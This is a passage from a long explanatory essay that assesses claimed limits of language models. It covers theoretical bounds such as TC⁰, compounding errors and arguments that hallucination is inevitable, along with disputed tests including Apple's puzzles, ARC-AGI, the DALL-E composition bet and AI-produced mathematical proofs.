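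Small models trained by He and colleagues solved the rotation problem perfectly for lists of up to 128 rotations when the models wrote down the orientation after each one. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 percent, which is what guessing among 60 orientations would give. Models trained to skip some of the intermediate orientations also did no better than guessing. The theorem doesn't explain this failure, because a few layers can combine several rotations in one pass.

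Their results for larger models were less clear. Qwen3-32B, an openly available Chinese model with 32 billion parameters, got 62 percent of the four-rotation lists right with its full chain and at most 3 percent without it. But without their chains, the Qwen3 models did equally badly on two simpler versions of the problem, which a single pass can solve in principle. Their failure without a chain may therefore reflect what they had learned rather than the limit on a single pass.

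In November 2026 Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that longer chains always add power. Let CoT(r) be the problems that transformers can solve with about r steps, where r depends on the input length n and is at least n. For any ε above zero, however small,

CoT(r) is strictly smaller than CoT(r^(1+ε))

Some problems are solvable with n^1.01 steps but not with n. Earlier results comparing transformers with Turing machines could show such a difference only between budgets as far apart as n and n⁹. Le and colleagues proved the finer result using padding, which means adding meaningless symbols to an input to make it longer. If a small increase in the budget made no new problems solvable, padding would imply the same for the next small increase. Repeating the argument would eventually contradict the time hierarchy theorem, proved in 1965. The result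 therefore does not depend on any unproved conjecture, and it means no fixed budget of this kind is enough for every solvable problem.

Researchers have also found the minimum number of steps for particular tasks. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head, the part that looks up earlier tokens, reads only one position at a time. According to *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), they showed that parity, multiplication and finding the median all need a number of steps at least proportional to the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's less restricted model can count, so it can compute parity in a single pass. Real attention heads blend many positions, so these minimums don't strictly apply to real transformers. However, Amiri and colleagues note that trained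 transformers often seem to need intermediate steps even where a single pass should suffice.

A model can also gain serial steps by running the same layers repeatedly before it produces each token. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that such looped transformers are no more powerful than circuits whose depth grows with the number of loops. With either chain of thought or looping, the limit depends on how much computation is available rather than on the model's design. A calculation that takes an ordinary program a billion steps might take a model a billion tokens of chain of thought, so writing the program and running it would take far less computation.

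### Conjectures behind the proofs

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a one-pass transformer stays within TC⁰, but nobody has proved that the rotation problem lies outside TC⁰. He et al. call that claim the only unproved assumption in their paper. A proof is far away, since according to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), researchers know of no specific problem that threshold circuits deeper than a small constant provably cannot solve. Most theorists expect the assumption to be true.

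Expert confidence in another conjecture about hard problems, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), proved misplaced in October 2026. ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying all the possibilities takes about 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n. Other researchers derived hundreds of further limits from ETH.

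OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic published its own refutation the next day. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits an internal research version of its model Claude. Aaronson's blog series *Podcast about the Topic* (2026) gave the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log n), which grows slightly more slowly than any true exponential and is therefore enough to make the hypothesis false.

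The claimed refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms. Many of the derived limits still hold in a weaker form. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) shows that the usual method of deriving them works with a weaker hypothesis, which rules out only running times like 2^(n^0.99) and leaves room for the new algorithms.

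The refutation doesn't affect the conjecture about TC⁰ or the conjecture that P ≠ NP, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time. AI has also confirmed a conjectured limit. In the same month, OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that if P ≠ NP, even good approximate answers to many optimisation problems are hard to find. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes from the failure of ETH that limits proved without unproven assumptions have become more important, though current techniques are far from proving such limits for general computers.

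### LeCun's argument from compounding errors

LeCun put forward a simpler argument in talks from 2023. Each token that a language model writes has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01, the probability is about 37 percent at 100 steps and 0.004 percent at 1,000 steps. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

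The formula is correct, but its results depend heavily on e:

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Longest task with at least a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 68 steps |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 692 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The length in the last column is about 0.69/e, so halving the error rate doubles it. Akshit Sinha and colleagues made this point in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent looks like a tiny gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of task that a model can usually finish.

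Sinha and colleagues also tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total as they received more words, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Models made more mistakes when their earlier answers in the conversation contained mistakes, even when the models were larger. For these models, errors compounded faster than LeCun's formula predicts. But models trained to reason in a chain of thought before answering did not show the effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

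The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Majumdar proves a more general version of exponential decay, but explicitly assumes a minimum rate of new errors at every step and a measure of error under which later tokens never repair earlier errors. If a verifier finds and fixes mistakes along the way, the decay slows.

Suppose each step of a task goes wrong 1 percent of the time, and a check repairs 90 percent of the errors before the next step. The effective error rate is then 0.1 percent. Six such checks after each step, if they fail independently, leave one error in a million unrepaired, and a task of a million steps would succeed 99 percent of the time. Shannon's theorem on noisy channels rests on a similar fact, that moderate redundancy can make errors very rare.

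A model that checks its own work may repeat the same mistake, so its checks are not independent. A compiler or a proof checker is much more dependable. Anthropic's 3-SAT result comes with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof, so any invalid step would have made the check fail. Majumdar expects checking to work well for code, where most errors show up close to where they occur, and badly for poetry, where the effect of a word may depend on lines the model hasn't written yet.

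Engineers have gotten around the argument in cases where they can lower the error rate or check the steps. LeCun could reply that training models to reason and connecting them to tools that check their work is the redesign he asked for. The original claim didn't define a major redesign, so we can't tell from its wording whether these changes count as one.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

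Several papers claim to prove that language models will always produce some false statements. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, by Mohsin and colleagues, brings the main arguments together. The first uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinities are larger than others.

If all the models in some class are listed as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all possible questions as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the correct answer to each question can be defined as anything other than what the model with the same number gives. Every model is then wrong on at least one question.

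The proof works because it defines the correct answers after the list of models is fixed, so that they contradict each model. It shows that for any such list there is a possible set of correct answers that no model on it fully matches, but not that every model must fail on the actual facts of geography or medicine. For any computable set of correct answers, there is a program that gets them all right.

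Mohsin and colleagues also claim that each model can be wrong on infinitely many questions. That is true, but their proof contains a slip. It assigns model number k mod (k+1) to question k, and k mod (k+1) is always k, so each model is assigned only one question. Assigning models to questions in the order 0, then 0, 1, then 0, 1, 2, and so on would repair the proof.

The second argument uses a real problem, Turing's question of whether a given program will ever stop. A model that always answers yes or no must be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, adding a table of corrections would produce a program that solves Turing's problem, which is impossible.

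But a model could run the program for an hour, answer "yes" if the program stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never make a false statement. The theorem rules out a system that always answers and is always right, but it doesn't prove that hallucination is inevitable.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, point out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, and otherwise said "I don't know." They also prove a limit for models that have had only their first training on text, before any further training. If such a model's probabilities match the data, its error rate on arbitrary facts such as birthdays will be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20 percent of the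 birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right is worth making. They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. For a model that is right with probability p, a guess is then worth on average

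p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer costs three points. A model has to judge its own confidence well to benefit from this, and one that abstains too often will be of little use.

Mohsin and colleagues' third argument is that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and that the number of training examples it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. Both claims are true of facts that the model has to hold in its parameters. A model that can search a database must learn how to look facts up, but it doesn't have to store them, and it can abstain when the search finds nothing.

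### The claim that learning human-like intelligence is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues argued more broadly that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and resources required grow too fast for anyone to manage, even with perfect data and ideal methods.

Their proof concerns a learner that can draw examples of situations and how people behave in them. In a reasonable time, the learner must produce a program that chooses a human-like behaviour at least slightly more often than chance. They showed that if a fast method could always do this, fast randomised algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nearly all computer scientists think that is false. The 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 don't change this, because they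 are not fast in the required sense.

Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the proof depends on an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof allows the examples to follow any pattern that a fast program could generate, including patterns designed to hide the solution to a hard problem. Human behaviour follows one particular pattern, and the proof doesn't show that this pattern is hard to learn.

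If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can solve every case of 3-SAT, including the hardest, but engineers routinely solve typical problems of this type with huge numbers of variables when they check chip designs. Similarly, nobody has an efficient way to learn every possible rule for labelling pictures, but networks learn to recognise cats because photographs of cats have a lot in common.

According to Guerzhoy, repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" precisely and then accounting for how each learning system learns some patterns more easily than others. Nobody has done either, and the theorem about arbitrary data neither proves nor disproves the claim about human-like AI, so that claim remains open.

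### How tight the general frameworks are

Mohsin and colleagues extend their framework to four other weaknesses, including poor use of long inputs. They attribute this weakness partly to training data that contains few very long documents, which is a matter of training rather than a fundamental limit. They also point out that attention has to divide its weight among more tokens as the input grows. If one relevant token competes with N − 1 others that all have the same lower score, its score must be higher by ln(N − 1) for it to get half of the total weight. The difference has to be 6.9 for 1,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million. This makes long inputs harder to use, but it is a weak limit because an input a thousand times longer requires only twice the difference.

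Majumdar's reliability ceiling rests on a sounder theorem, but how much it limits a model's usefulness depends on how many different outputs the user would accept. Majumdar's main result on this gives a minimum probability of failure,

(H(Y) − log 2N) / (L log V) − R*

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output, N is the largest number of reference answers that a single output can satisfy, L is the output's length in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary and R* is the share of the uncertainty that the request removes.

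Suppose a user requests 100 tokens of text from a vocabulary of 50,000, and the request settles 40 of the 400 bits of uncertainty about the text. If the user would accept only one exact text, the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 16 percent. The true rate would be almost 100 percent, because the model would have to guess the other 360 bits. If one output could satisfy 2^250 different reference answers, the formula gives a minimum below zero, which guarantees nothing. The bound is valid but too loose to predict how well a model will write.

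Majumdar also compares scores on public benchmarks, where the best models cluster well below full marks in creative writing but close to full marks in mathematics. This fits the theory, but the scores could also cluster because models with similar training have similar weaknesses, and a later model could still score higher. In the same paper, Majumdar derives a scaling law from the structure of the training tasks. The derivation assumes that certain properties of those tasks already follow power laws, and a full explanation of scaling laws would also have to explain why they do.

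### Which theorems still bind deployed systems

| Theorem or formula | Wider claim | Verdict on the wider claim | Systems still subject to the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of threshold units cannot compute XOR | Networks with more layers are a dead end | Overturned | Any single-layer perceptron |
| A one-pass transformer stays within TC⁰ | Scaling up transformers has an inherent weakness | Bypassed | Models that answer without intermediate steps |
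| Independent, permanent errors compound exponentially | Language models cannot produce long, correct answers | Bypassed | Long tasks that nobody can check along the way |
| No system can answer every question correctly | Hallucination is inevitable | Bypassed | Systems that must always answer |
| No fast method learns from all possible data, if NP problems are hard | Learning human-like intelligence is intractable | Open | Learners facing arbitrary data |
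| A model cannot recover information missing from its input | Some tasks have a reliability ceiling at any scale | Held | Every system, until it gets more information |

The limit on one-pass transformers matters most in products that save money by leaving out the chain of thought. He and colleagues cite Jev, a model released in 2026 that returns probabilities for a set of answers after a single pass. It is meant for jobs such as sorting requests, where one pass should be enough. The limit also applies to diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over multiple rounds, if the number of rounds stays fixed as the input grows.

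The same reasoning applies when a model grades another model's work in one pass, a method developers often use in training. The grader can check a long solution if each step follows simply from the ones before it. But if the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, no one-pass grader can reliably check a solution that skips over a long calculation. Shortening a model's reasoning to save tokens may therefore make its mistakes harder to catch.

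## Failed tests offered as proof of a ceiling

Since 2022, researchers and critics have repeatedly taken a model's failure on a test as a sign of a permanent limit. Later systems passed most of these tests, though sometimes by a method that the original claim had not ruled out.

### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on problems made of many small steps, including long multiplication. ChatGPT multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 55 percent of the time, and GPT-4 59 percent. With longer numbers, accuracy fell to almost zero.

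The team then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on fully worked solutions gave the same result. Two much longer training runs, which together cost $90,000, didn't help either.

The models' partly correct answers suggested that they were using shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get it right from a memorised table. Dziri and colleagues found that models had learned several shortcuts of this kind. They concluded that producing an answer one word at a time creates a fundamental problem, and that telling the model to work step by step would not solve it.

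There was no theoretical reason to expect the failure to last, because constant-depth circuits can multiply. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Stuart Shieber and Yejin Choi, who also co-wrote *Faith and Fate*, trained GPT-2 Small to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. GPT-2 Small has less than a thousandth of GPT-3's parameters. The researchers first trained it to write out every step, then gradually removed the steps from the training examples. But the model was trained on nine-digit numbers, so its success doesn't contradict the finding that models trained on short problems fail on longer ones.

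Models trained to reason before answering did better without such special preparation. Deng found in early 2025 that OpenAI's o3-mini multiplied fairly reliably up to about 13 digits by 13. A problem of that size takes 169 one-digit products, compared with 9 for a three-digit problem. A model that can run code now gets exact products of much longer numbers from an ordinary multiplication routine. Taken literally, the 2023 conclusion was about instructing a model to show its steps, and developers got these better results by changing the training and adding tools.

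### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known dispute of this kind began in June 2025, when a team at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

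One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude was almost perfect with five disks but began to fail at around eight, and with more disks every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Including the solution method in the prompt made hardly any difference. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

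Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also acknowledged that their puzzles represent a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

A sudden collapse does not by itself indicate a barrier. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so even a small, constant error rate can produce a steep drop as it compounds, as in LeCun's argument. The table assumes a 0.3 percent chance of error per move and 10 tokens per move, the estimate used in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to Apple.

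| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Chance of no error at 0.3% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 91% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 46% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 5% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 0.0005% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero |

A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but erred before its fiftieth move with 12.

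Lawsen, who said Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing, blamed the test for the failures. A full list of moves for 13 disks would exceed the limit of 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed at that size. But the failures started at eight disks, where a solution needs only about 4 percent of the limit. Lawsen argued that models cut long answers short before they reach the limit. In one replication, a model had stopped partway with a remark about not making the output too long.

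In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. The result shows that the models could state the method, though they may have been recalling code from their training data, since the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. It doesn't show that they could carry out the method step by step, which is what Apple had tested.

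The most serious error was in a different puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. If the boat holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but Apple included such cases and counted them as failures. This error doesn't explain why Claude also failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

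*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long outputs, it asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so output length was not the whole explanation. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving the same disks back and forth without finishing.

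On solvable River Crossing puzzles, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues think those cases are hard because very few sequences of moves solve them. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and a collapse at a certain length on one puzzle is weak evidence about other puzzles.

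In November 2025, researchers at the technology company Cognizant completed the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They used a small OpenAI model with no special training in reasoning. Each request gave the model the current position and the method and asked for a single move. The software repeated the request until one answer led by a set number of votes. This got around the limit on long execution with a weaker model than some Apple had tested, but people had supplied the method and divided up the work.

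Researchers still use these puzzles to study long tasks. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and for Apple's checkers puzzle, then requires them to write out each move and the resulting position without using tools. This format separates mistakes in choosing a move from mistakes in tracking the pieces.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The French computer scientist François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. People solve a typical task in about 30 seconds. Language models scored poorly for years, with GPT-3 at 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o at 5 percent in 2024.

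In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7 percent on ARC-AGI, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated". Chollet noted in a statement reproduced by Willison (2024) that OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public practice tasks.

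Chollet's foundation has since released two harder versions of the test. The third version consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

| Version | Early AI score | Best score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 24% (winner of the 2025 competition) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.26% (best model at launch) | 100% |

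The latest scores come from ARC Prize's public leaderboard. Models took five years to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and less than six months to do well on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) put the human score on the new games at 100 percent, meaning that people can solve every game. An average player scores much lower on the benchmark's scale, which also counts how many moves a player needs. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average human tester would score 48 percent on the public games.

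The series also shows the risk of inferring a ceiling from a test that people pass and machines fail. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes its aim as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and it designs a new version as models catch up with the old one. As long as any gap remains, good designers can find a test on which AI scores very low. Such a test shows where current models are weak but not how long the weakness will last.

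High scores on the first two versions also call for caution, because they may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. The foundation suspects that developers have trained models on huge numbers of these, deliberately or not. In one of the foundation's tests, Gemini 3 in its reasoning matched each number to the benchmark's standard colour, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

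### How memory settings changed the score

In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, although it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the failure to the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a game's record when the record became too long.

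OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but Chollet accepted this kind of change. He told The Decoder, for *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness built for the benchmark would be unfair, while general settings available to every customer are acceptable. His foundation now publishes results for both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these figures for OpenAI's next flagship model, released in September:

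| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's memory settings | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's memory settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Memory mattered more than reasoning effort. With OpenAI's settings and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 percentage points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although the scores came from different tests. Even with the foundation's own harness, the best OpenAI score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent in about two months.

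Astra still cost more than a person. The foundation paid human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. The test used only some of the benchmark's few hundred games, so Astra's cheapest run cost considerably more per game.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep one advantage, which was learning a new game in fewer moves. But Astra used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize doesn't consider this proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

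### The bet on image composition

Most arguments about AI limits are never settled, because nobody fixes the criteria beforehand. A $100 bet from June 2022 is an exception. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it often mixed up the parts of a complicated request. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected slightly better models to fix this within months. A reader called Vitor thought DALL-E 2 failed because it had no internal model of the world, and that solving the problem would be about as hard as solving AI as a whole.

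Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts, such as a library scene in stained glass where a raven holding a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

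| Date | Model | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 (Alexander counted 3) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3, by Alexander's own count |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 |

Alexander declared victory after three months, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, so the data-labelling company Surge AI had its staff check the images. The staff judged that the images met only one prompt, and Alexander withdrew the claim. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were also too optimistic about the pace. *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of a 90 percent chance that a model would satisfy Surge AI's founder during 2023, but none did. In June 2025 Gwern agreed that Alexander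 had won.

The bet required only occasional success. A model that drew each scene correctly one time in five would have an 89 percent chance of getting a given scene right at least once in ten tries, and about a 99 percent chance of winning the bet. ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, which was much better than the bet required.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that it showed mastery. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, with a prompt for a fox holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven.

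Vitor claimed that solving the problem would require something close to full AI, but he did not specify which prompts would count as solving it, so only the bet has a clear result. Marcus made a new, checkable forecast that failures of this kind will still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. If they are, that will support his view of the pace of progress more than his explanation for the failures.

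Image models have kept improving. In 2022, Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what they got wrong. Willison (2026) shared a picture from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. The astronaut's toes grip oddly, and the model added a road sign nobody requested.

### LeCun's object on a moving table

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun gave an unusually precise example of a limit. When someone pushes a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this because it is so obvious, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

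OpenAI released the first version of ChatGPT that November. It had learned only from text but could answer the question correctly, which overturned LeCun's claim in less than a year. Most of its training text was older than the interview, so it probably had not memorised the answer. LeCun had assumed that a model can learn a fact only if some text states it, but stories about cups on trays and passengers on trains imply the same fact.

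LeCun's example turned out to be wrong, and it was the part of his argument that anyone could check. But giving the right answer in words is much easier than predicting how a real stack of plates will slide, and his broader claim, that text alone can't produce human-level understanding of the physical world, is still open.

### The claim that models cannot produce new knowledge

Many critics have argued that language models can only rearrange what people already know. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) called going beyond existing knowledge perhaps the last barrier that models might not cross. Carlini, a computer scientist who had been wrong about earlier barriers, asked sceptics to commit in advance to what would change their minds. He found this barrier hard to define because most new results apply old ideas to different problems.

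One argument for the claim is that, according to information theory, processing data can't create information about the outside world. This argument is stronger in experimental science, where someone has to make new measurements, than in mathematics. A theorem already follows from its axioms, so a proof adds no information in that technical sense, whether a person or a machine finds it, but people still learn something from it that nobody knew before.

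Mathematics is therefore a good test, and the results were clear by autumn 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI released its AI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson's blog quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof uses a completely new construction. That counts against the idea that the model only combined known pieces.

People contributed to OpenAI's results mostly by choosing the questions. On the same day, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. By that count, the model solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them. People had also posed the problems and written the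 earlier mathematics that the model learned from.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude cooperated more closely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November. Mowshowitz quotes his description of guiding the approach himself until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean community certified it the next day after several independent checks. A 76,000-line version followed within a week. How much credit each deserves is hard to say, but the theorem had not been proved before, and Alpöge could not have copied the proof from anyone.

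These proofs overturn the claim that models can't produce new knowledge, but narrower versions of it remain open. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they have enough knowledge of it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. Mathematics meets both conditions, especially when a computer can check each proof, so the autumn's results fit that view. The foundation also considered "paradigm-shifting innovation" well out of reach, but gave no test for it.

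*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as the use of known ones. Inventing a fruitful question or concept is a different skill from proving someone else's conjecture, and the best-known proofs of 2026 answered questions that people had asked.

### Failures that have persisted

Some weaknesses remain even in the newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since November, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory settings but 70.3 percent in the standard harness, according to Faisal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, at 81.2 percent. In the standard harness, a model must decide which notes to keep and can't rely on software to preserve its reasoning. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to do this.

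Smaller models do far worse. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89 percent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 2.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Scores on ARC Prize's leaderboard thus depend heavily on the kind of task, even though all three versions use abstract grids.

The software around a smaller model can make up much of the difference. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from an openly available Qwen model that could write scripts and keep files on each game's rules. It ran for nine hours on one graphics card, without internet access, and scored 75.6 percent on the competition's public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. The competition used a different set of games, so this score isn't directly comparable with the others, but it is far above the 0.26 percent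 that the best models scored in March. The $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3 is still unclaimed.

### What would justify inferring a ceiling

A failed test is evidence about one model with one prompt and a certain budget, and that evidence is weaker than it looks when the number of attempts is small. If a model fails all 25 attempts at a puzzle, as in Apple's hardest cases, its true success rate could still be as high as 11 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). A system with that success rate and a reliable way to check answers would have about a 99 percent chance of solving the puzzle within 40 attempts.

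To infer a ceiling from a failed test, researchers would have to rule out the ordinary explanations for the failure. The River Crossing dispute shows the need to confirm that every puzzle has a solution, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a change in memory can matter. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with larger budgets, with tools and on later models. If the score stayed flat throughout, that would be good evidence of a limit on that kind of system. To extend the limit to systems nobody has built yet, they would need to identify a cause that those systems must share, such as information missing from the request.

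The best candidate is the failure on ARC-AGI-1 of base models, language models that have learned to predict text but don't reason at length before they answer. Their scores rose only from 0 to 5 percent in the four years to 2024, even though developers made them much larger. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the newest base models still did poorly in March 2026. It explains that without extra computation when answering, a model can mostly just retrieve and blend patterns from its training data.

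So far, people have been right to doubt that larger base models alone would solve these puzzles. But some took the same scores as a limit on language models in general, which was wrong because o3 was also a language model, one that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering.

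## Measured returns from scale and the supply of data, chips and power

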